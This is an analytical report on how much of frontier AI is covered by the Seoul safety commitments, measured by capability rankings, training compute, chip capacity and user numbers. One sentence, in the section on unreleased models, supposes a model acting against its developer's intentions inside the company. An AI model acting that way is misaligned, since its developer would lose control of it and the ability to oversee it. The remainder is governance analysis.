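The measured lag also depends on the index. Using version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, half its lag on the ECI. This lag is the time since another model first reached the same level, so it can be short even when the current leader is far ahead. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in that comparison, the same as GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

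Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of 29 May 2026, that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, or about 7 points. At 14 points a year, closing an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months (own calculation), so the lag seems longer when calculated from points.

Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open-weight models are. Developers can prepare their models for well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were about 8–10 months behind on eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, but only 4–6 months behind on nine public ones. This difference fits Epoch AI's concern, though the exact numbers are uncertain because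 the comparison rests on about 110 data points. On a separate Epoch AI test from 2026, in which models reason about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded instead that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". That report mainly describes progress in 2025. The later ECI data don't support a claim that strong, since the best Chinese model was still five points behind in September 2026. Most of the evidence fits a lag of roughly four to ten months, with the longer figures coming from tests that are harder to prepare for.

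None of these estimates directly measures how far non-signatories lag, because Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese signatories that publish open-weight models, and Thinking Machines is an American non-signatory. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was 27 points behind the leader, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is not open-weight, was 13 points behind. Using the open-weight gap would therefore have made non-signatories look much weaker than they were.

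A larger gap on the index does not always mean that a company has fallen behind. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of the leading model. Kimi K3's successor trailed by 13 points in October, but on a new version of the index with different tests, so the new tests could explain part of the increase.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can test, but companies often have stronger unreleased ones. These models matter here because the Seoul Commitments apply to development as well as deployment. An unreleased model could also cause harm if someone stole it or if it acted against its developer's intentions inside the company.

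Public data contain little information about unreleased models. Epoch AI's dataset, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "Unreleased", with no ECI score. Some companies measure their internal models themselves. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the institute, describes how Anthropic adapted the ECI and added many private benchmarks. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, so researchers can't simply use them to place its internal models in the public ranking.

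The companies that lead the public rankings seem likely to have the best unreleased models too, though this is an inference. If they do, coverage of all frontier models is probably at least as high as coverage of the released ones. However, a non-signatory might be holding back a strong model, and a company that never releases anything won't appear in a public ranking. The unreleased part belongs in the unknown quantity X, and its size is also unknown.

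A ranking can also include models that the public cannot use. Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index in mid-June 2026, when Artificial Analysis noted that it was "not currently available for use". It was still correct to count the model when measuring coverage by capability, because it existed and Anthropic remained responsible for it. Its rank was little evidence of what people were using that month.

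### Specialised models

General rankings also miss models that are very good at one thing. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained on protein or DNA sequences may not be able to take most of the tests, since it doesn't answer questions about law or write software. Epoch AI keeps models trained on biological data in a separate dataset.

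The Seoul Commitments apply only to general-purpose AI, so leaving other models out of the denominator is consistent with their scope. Including those models would lower model-level coverage because the commitments don't apply to them. Developer-level coverage could rise or fall, depending on who made the added models.

The omission is more serious for anyone using coverage to judge how much dangerous capability is subject to safety promises. A specialised biology model might create a severe risk while being far from the top of any general ranking. Separate rankings for each kind of risk would help. Epoch AI already has one for cyber abilities, which includes tests that aren't part of the general ECI and can score models that have no general score. Coverage of the top ten cyber models could differ from the 90% for general models, because a company can be strong in one field without leading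 overall.

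## Measuring coverage by training compute

Coverage by training compute is the signatories' share of the computation used to train AI models. Developers can estimate how much compute a training run needs before starting it, whereas models can be ranked by capability only once someone can test them. Outsiders can also use chip sales, electricity use and company accounts to estimate some of the compute that developers don't disclose for large training runs.

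However, people use the word "compute" for several different quantities, so a claim that signatories have most of it could refer to any of those below.

| Quantity | Unit | Date of data | Seoul coverage | Joint Commitment coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in known final training runs above 10^25 FLOP | FLOP | Mid-2025 | 96% | 88% |
| Known models above 10^25 FLOP | Models | Mid-2025 | 91% | 73% |
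| Computing capacity that developers use | H100-equivalents | December 2025 | 38% from five developers alone | 38% from the same five |
| Computing capacity that companies own | H100-equivalents | December 2025 | About 66% | About 39% |

*Own calculations from Epoch AI's data, using the lists of signatories as of late 2026.*

In the strict sense, training compute is only the calculation done in final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Counting models above a compute threshold relies on the same estimates, but a model just past the threshold counts as much as one with forty times its compute.

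Computing capacity is how fast a set of chips can calculate, so it doesn't measure training directly. The same chips can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. Rented chips count toward the AI developer in figures for capacity used, but toward the cloud company in figures for capacity owned.

### How much computing goes into final runs

Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on computing. Before a final run, a company also pays for experiments, model-generated training data, and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three Seoul signatories, including Zhipu (now Z.ai).

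| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D computing, but only about 15 times as much on final training runs (own calculation). Measuring only final runs therefore makes MiniMax look closer to OpenAI than measuring all R&D computing would.

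A company behind the frontier can skip some experiments because it already knows what worked for others. If this explains MiniMax's high ratio, non-signatories such as DeepSeek might also account for a larger share of final-run compute than of R&D compute. But Zhipu is behind the frontier too, and its ratio is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Their figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

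### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed runs

Most developers of leading closed models don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models and estimates the missing figures in several ways.

The simplest way to estimate training compute is from the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. By this rule, a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of similar size.

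Another method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks would take about 5,300 of them. No real run keeps its chips at full speed, though, and Denain and Wu assume 15–35% of full speed for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. At that rate, the run would need between 15,000 and 35,000 chips (own calculation).

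Sometimes the best evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its training cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

If even that is missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value.

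Benchmark scores can't be used to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models can raise their scores by using more compute when they answer. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, but places them above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI had enough chips and probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

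| Developer | At least 10^25 FLOP | Of these, above 10^26 FLOP | Signed the Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| xAI | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Aramco | 1 | 0 | No |
| ByteDance | 1 | 0 | No |
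| Huawei | 1 | 0 | No |
| **Total** | **33** | **2** | **30 of 33 models (91%)** |

*Own count from Epoch AI's list.*

The two models above 10^26 FLOP are Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. Epoch AI separately puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so signatories account for all three known models above that threshold. The count is uncertain because Claude Opus 4 may have used as little as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) guesses that it cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest a higher figure. Neither uncertainty affects coverage, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed.

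Coverage above 10^25 FLOP is less certain. Epoch AI found another 22 models, including the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance, that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. If all 22 were above it and came from non-signatories, coverage would drop to 30 of 55 models, or 55% (own calculation). That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the coverage figure depends on models near the cut-off.

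The cut-off also excludes some of the most important non-signatories. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba rank highly on capability but have no models on the list. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the threshold. Inflection still has two models on the list from before most of its staff left, because the list includes past training runs by companies that no longer compete at the frontier.

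Coverage is higher when measured by training FLOP than by number of models. The 25 models with a numerical estimate used about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP in total, and signatories account for 96% of that (own calculation). Grok-3 makes up 37% of the total. The eight models without an estimate all come from OpenAI and Google, which are both signatories, so including them would raise coverage. Including the many models below 10^25 FLOP would probably lower it.

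Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the FLOP in Epoch AI's database by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This split can't be used to measure coverage, because two of the Chinese companies with well-known models, Zhipu and MiniMax, have signed voluntary safety commitments.

### The age of the training data

These figures provide little information about training in late 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI said its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 was limited. Grok 4 still had the largest known training run when Epoch AI updated its overview after September 2026, although xAI had released it more than a year earlier.

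The missing runs could easily have used more compute than the known ones. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the combined total of the 25 models that have compute estimates (own calculation).

Older forecasts suggest that many models above 10^26 FLOP are missing too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) had a median forecast of 24 for the end of 2026. Only three such models have a known developer and estimated compute, so if there are now 30, coverage could be anywhere from 10% to 100% (own calculation). The true figure is probably towards the top of that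 range, because most of the companies that can afford such runs are signatories. This is a judgement based on who has the money and chips, and it can't be confirmed from the record of training runs.

### Computing capacity that developers use

Data on computing capacity are more recent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers used at the end of 2025. All five have signed both the Seoul Commitments and the Joint Commitment.

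| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of a world total of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 3.8% |
| **Sum of medians** | **6.127** | | **38%** |

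*Estimates from Epoch AI; the sum and shares are own calculations.*

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic, each chip can perform per second. A Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are maximum speeds, and actual performance depends on the work the chips do.

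The best evidence of OpenAI's computing capacity is the power supply of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that this was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI used this figure and the specifications of the chips that OpenAI had probably rented to estimate its computing capacity. It got a broadly similar estimate from OpenAI's reported $16 billion of spending on cloud computing in 2025 and plausible rental prices.

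Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty by running each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and taking the middle 90% of the results as the interval. The interval for xAI is narrow because most of the company's capacity is in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Google DeepMind's is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

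The denominator is uncertain as well. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some of those chips weren't running yet. About 16 million were in use if chips start running three months after they are sold, and about 12 million if they take six months.

| World total (million H100-equivalents) | Five developers' share | If all five are at the low end | If all five are at the high end |
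|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (two-quarter delay) | 51% | 35% | 73% |
| 16 (one-quarter delay) | 38% | 27% | 55% |
| 20 (all chips sold) | 31% | 21% | 44% |

*Own calculations from Epoch AI's estimates.*

The total of 20 million understates the five developers' share because it includes chips not yet installed, while the developers' capacity includes only working chips. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference figure. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, which is consistent with a one-quarter delay. By late 2025 installation took only weeks, but chip makers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware.

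The last two columns of the table show extreme cases. The five estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all too low by that much, so the real uncertainty for a given world total is smaller.

These percentages understate Seoul coverage because they leave out the other 15 signatories, which also use chips. Epoch AI doesn't know how much capacity Amazon and Microsoft devote to their own frontier models, for example. It thinks the remaining capacity probably goes to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that recommend videos and advertisements. If the world total is 16 million, the five developers have 38%, and almost all of the other 62% belongs in the unknown X. The data don't show whether signatories use most of the world's AI capacity.

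A denominator limited to frontier developers would give a much higher figure. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If non-signatories used all of these for frontier AI, and no other non-signatory had significant capacity, the five developers would have 86% of the total (own calculation). This is only a rough illustration, because some of those chips belong to signatories or are used for other work, but Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's estimates of capacity used don't include any Chinese developer yet.

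Capacity used also includes inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly equally between R&D and inference in 2025. If final training runs took about a tenth of R&D computing, as in 2024, they accounted for only about 5% of OpenAI's total computing (own calculation). Calling all 1.743 million H100-equivalents "training compute" would therefore be badly misleading.

The signatories' share has probably grown since December 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while its November 2026 figures show world computing capacity growing 2.6-fold. Spending growth somewhat overstates the difference because rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. The December figures are also quickly becoming outdated. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the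 third quarter of 2026, about a third of what all five developers were using nine months earlier (own calculation).

### Computing capacity that companies own

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta rent out much of their capacity through cloud businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

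The 71% overstates Seoul coverage because it includes Oracle, which hasn't signed. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025 and less in earlier years. Its share of all AI chips must be smaller, since Google and others have many chips that Nvidia didn't make. The four signatories therefore own at least 63% of the world total. xAI's data centres in Memphis add about three percentage points, for a total of about 66% (own calculation).

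Neither these companies nor Chinese owners hold roughly a fifth of the world's capacity. If signatories owned all of that fifth, coverage would be about 87%. The true figure is probably closer to 66%, because the fifth includes specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which hasn't signed.

Joint Commitment coverage is much lower, at about 39% (own calculation). Among the signatories, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Meta 2.3 million and xAI 550,000. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed but own very few chips, and Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

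The Chinese share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle past American export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That would be a large number for one developer but is about 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 (own calculation). Rented chips could matter more, but their number is unknown.

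### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Even a precise figure for training compute is useful only if compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler argue that the relationship is strong enough for compute to serve as a first filter. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, smaller errors usually mean better capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

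A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. The measure is also hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, using an optimistic rental price. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

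Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods have allowed small models to outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also objects that nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number, and that the rules leave loopholes in how to count FLOP. Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes with each year's models and combines several measures.

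Hooker wrote this while leading the research lab of Cohere, a Seoul signatory, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeated the argument for policymakers. Cohere has an obvious interest in rules that don't treat a model's size as a measure of its danger, though that doesn't invalidate the examples of small models outperforming large ones.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. A first filter only has to find models that deserve closer testing, and the tests can then clear the harmless ones. This is a reasonable defence of counting models above a threshold, but it doesn't justify adding up FLOP, which assumes that a model with ten times the compute matters ten times as much. Grok 4 is a counterexample. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments didn't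 find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's argument. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning a model afterwards usually took about 1% as much compute. Developers then greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without loss of performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training matches an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of later training.

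This is probably how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. GPT-5 was the best model on the ECI in September 2025, but a ranking by training compute would have put it behind GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this prediction without newer estimates for closed models.

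Reasoning models weaken the measure in another way, because they also improve when they do more calculation per answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that counts powers of ten:

effective compute = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten in inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation: 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would be far below both thresholds, but its performance would match that of a model above them. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly suggests that extra inference could replace 99% of the training compute for a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP.

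Ord adds that many methods stop helping after a certain amount of inference, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The rule therefore can't produce a corrected FLOP figure for a whole model. One user might run the model with 10,000 times the usual inference while everyone else runs it normally.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a more direct problem for measuring coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it can produce comparable capabilities with much less compute. If a non-signatory distils a signatory's model, the large original run counts as covered, while the copy adds little to the uncovered total. Signatories distil other companies' models too. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax, a signatory, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

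Progress in training methods has a similar effect over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that returns to scale diminish, so the advantage of the largest models over cheaper ones shrinks. If so, signatories could still account for nearly all the compute used in large training runs even as their lead in capability disappeared.

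## Measuring coverage by number of users

Coverage by number of users is the share of AI users who get their AI from a company that has signed the commitments. The signatories' share of training compute doesn't measure this.

The number of users is a suitable denominator for harms that happen to users one at a time. A chatbot can give someone bad medical advice, talk them into a false belief or take the place of their friends, and each additional user is another person who could be harmed. The severe risks in the Seoul Commitments don't grow with the number of users in the same way, because one person who builds a biological weapon with a model's help could do more damage than a billion people who use it for everyday tasks. Since the commitments concern these severe risks, even 100% coverage by users wouldn't mean that companies had promised every user anything about bad advice or dependence.

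### The latest user figures

Most of the signatories' figures below are in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which also compares how the companies count users. The latest ChatGPT figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and the latest Gemini figure from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The Chinese figures come from 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) and are estimates by the market-research company QuestMobile.

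| Service | Signed Seoul | Users | Period | Date | Reported or estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app (Google) | Yes | Over 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 | Alphabet, Google's parent |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | About 245 million | Monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
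| Grok (xAI) | Yes | 117 million | Monthly | March 2026 | SpaceX |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | No | 382 million | Monthly | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | No | 167 million | Monthly | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | No | 130 million | Monthly | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | No | – | – | – | – |

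None of these figures is a daily count. Google's chief executive said in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, but he gave no number (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

The table has no user count for Copilot or Yuanbao. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using up credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, but a growth rate can't be added to a count of users. Leaving out Copilot lowers measured coverage, and leaving out Yuanbao raises it.

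A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, because someone who opens an assistant once a month is counted every month but in only about one week out of four. ChatGPT's lead, with 1.2 billion weekly users to Gemini's 1 billion monthly users, would therefore be larger if both were counted over the same period.

Companies also choose their own counting methods. Sensor Tower, which uses the same method to estimate use of every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google announced 900 million. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion. SpaceX doesn't explain in its filing how it counts people who use Grok inside X, the social network.

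Some of the figures are also old. Meta last gave a total for Meta AI 19 months ago. Claude's number is from May, and Similarweb, another analytics company, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Even ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据：周活跃用户达12亿，两个月新增2亿* (2026).

### Why the figures can't be added

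Adding up the table gives 3.56 billion users for signatories and 679 million for non-signatories, which would make coverage 84% (own calculation). But many people use more than one assistant. If a student asks ChatGPT about an essay and Meta AI about a film, OpenAI and Meta both count that student, so the total includes the same person twice.

If service A has A users and service B has B users, then:

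distinct users = A + B − people who use both

OpenAI can't see who uses Gemini and Google can't see who uses ChatGPT, so neither company can supply the last number. Without it, only a range is possible:

larger of A and B ≤ distinct users ≤ A + B

The number is lowest if everyone who uses the smaller service also uses the larger one, and highest if nobody uses both.

American data show how wide this range can be. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of US internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026 and 21.8% will use Gemini. The two figures share the same period and base, which makes them unusually easy to compare, but the share using at least one of the two could still be anything from 30% to 51.8% (own calculation). Adding Claude, at 5.4%, raises the upper limit to 57.2% and leaves the lower limit at 30%. The forecast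 is therefore not enough to determine whether half of US internet users will use at least one of these assistants each week.

The same rule works for any number of services. The table gives user numbers for five of the signatories' services. Together, these have between 1.2 billion distinct users, if everyone who uses the other four also uses ChatGPT, and about 3.56 billion, if nobody uses more than one. The upper figure is slightly too low because it omits Copilot and counts ChatGPT's weekly users, who must be fewer than its monthly users.

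For non-signatories, a national estimate is a better starting point than the sum of three apps. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports an estimate by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) of more than 700 million generative AI users in China, over half the population. *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026) dates the figure to the end of June 2026. CNNIC counts people rather than accounts, so someone who uses both Doubao and DeepSeek is counted once. The total also includes people who use Yuanbao or Moonshot's Kimi.

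Suppose that all 700 million use only non-signatories' services and that non-signatories have no users elsewhere. Then:

coverage = signatories' distinct users ÷ (signatories' distinct users + 700 million)

This gives coverage of 63% if signatories have 1.2 billion distinct users and 84% if they have 3.56 billion (own calculation, with data from May 2025 to December 2026). The upper figure matches the simple sum because both assume nobody uses more than one signatory's services.

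Both assumptions about non-signatories are slightly wrong. Some of the 700 million use models from Zhipu or MiniMax, which have signed, and counting them correctly would raise coverage. DeepSeek and Qwen also have users outside China, and including the ones who don't use any signatory's service would lower coverage.

Some people must use both signatories' and non-signatories' services. This overlap raises coverage if using one signatory's service is enough to count as covered. If 100 million of the 1.2 billion signatory users were also among the 700 million in China, coverage would be 67% instead of 63% (own calculation). It could in theory reach 100%, but the overlap in China is probably small because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't officially offer their assistants on the mainland.

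The true figure is unlikely to be at either end of the range. Meta AI reaches people through WhatsApp and Instagram, and it would be surprising if all of them, or hardly any, also used ChatGPT every week. The most plausible coverage seems to be between 70% and 80%, which assumes that signatories have between 1.6 and 2.8 billion distinct users (own calculation).

Joint Commitment coverage has the same limits, because all five signatories with a user count have signed both documents. The two results are therefore much closer than when coverage is measured by computing capacity owned. A user count for Copilot could separate them, but only by the number of people who use Copilot and none of the other five.

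### Surveys of individuals

A survey avoids double counting because each respondent counts once, however many services they name. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds 400 who use ChatGPT, 300 who use Gemini and 150 who use DeepSeek. Adding these gives 850 users, but the respondents might divide up as follows.

| Respondents (invented numbers) | People |
|---|---|
| Use only ChatGPT, Gemini or both | 450 |
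| Use DeepSeek and at least one of the other two | 60 |
| Use only DeepSeek | 90 |
| Use none of the three | 400 |

Only 600 people use any of these services, and 510 of them use a signatory's, so coverage is 85%. If the 60 people in the second row didn't count as covered, it would be 75%. This difference can't be calculated from company totals, because it depends on how many people use both a signatory's service and a non-signatory's.

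*我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026) describes a recent example, a CNNIC report that draws on the centre's latest survey data. Of the generative AI users in the survey, 76.0% used it to answer questions, 47.8% for images or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work summaries, minutes or slides. These shares add up to 194%, so the average user chose about two of the four purposes (own calculation). Someone who chose all four still counts once towards the total of more than 700 million users.

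Zheng's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so the precision of these results is hard to judge. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. In China's population of roughly 1.4 billion, that is about 42 million people (own calculation), or about a third of DeepSeek's monthly users.

The CNNIC findings also don't divide users by developer, so they aren't enough to calculate coverage. A suitable survey would ask people in many countries to name every AI service they had used in the past month. Epoch AI publishes downloadable polling data on AI use, with rounds from March and July 2026. Such data can show how many people use more than one service if the questions name the services and the file keeps each respondent's answers together.

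Unlike company records, surveys rely on people knowing and remembering what they used. Someone who reads an AI-written answer above a list of search results may sincerely say that they never use AI.

### AI inside search engines and social apps

Whether someone who reads an AI-generated answer in a search engine counts as an AI user depends partly on the harm in question. A wrong answer about a medicine is just as wrong in search results as in a chatbot conversation, so a count meant to track bad advice should include everyone who reads AI answers in either place. Emotional dependence is much less likely to come from reading a short search summary, so for that harm it makes more sense to count only people who hold conversations with AI.

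Google has both kinds of product. AI Overviews are summaries that appear in ordinary search results without anyone asking for them, while AI Mode lets people ask an AI questions and follow-ups. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users, and that in June more than 140 million people had used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about videos. Many of them probably use the Gemini app as well, so even one company's user counts can't simply be added up. The three products together have between 1 billion and 2.14 billion distinct users (own calculation).

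Meta doesn't say how many people see AI in its apps. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, but counting all of them as AI users would greatly overstate AI use. X, for example, had about 550 million users in March 2026, and Social Media Today calculates that Grok's 117 million users equal only about 21% of that number. Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August, had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October.

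The Chinese data have the same problem. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) reports 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants in September 2026, far more than CNNIC's 700 million in June. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 450 million. QuestMobile's total is also close to the 1.154 billion monthly users it reports for WeChat, China's largest app, in the first half of the year. The total for assistants probably includes those inside other apps, or counts some people more than once.

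The table shows Seoul coverage under three definitions of use. It assumes that nobody uses both a signatory's and a non-signatory's service.

| Who counts as a user | Signatories' distinct users | Non-signatories' distinct users | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use a separate assistant | 1.2–2.45 billion | 0.38–0.68 billion | 64–86% |
| Also people who choose to use AI inside another product | 1.2–4.7 billion | 0.7–1.157 billion | 51–87% |
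| Everyone who opens a product that might contain AI | At least 3.64 billion | At most 1.4 billion | At least 72% |

*Own calculations from data of May 2025 to December 2026.*

The first row includes ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Claude for signatories, and the Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek apps for China. The second adds Meta AI, Grok, AI Mode and Ask YouTube for signatories, and uses the CNNIC and QuestMobile totals for China. The third counts everyone who uses Meta's apps as covered and everyone in China as uncovered. It leaves out ByteDance's TikTok, but most TikTok users outside China probably also use something from Google or Meta, so they would count as covered.

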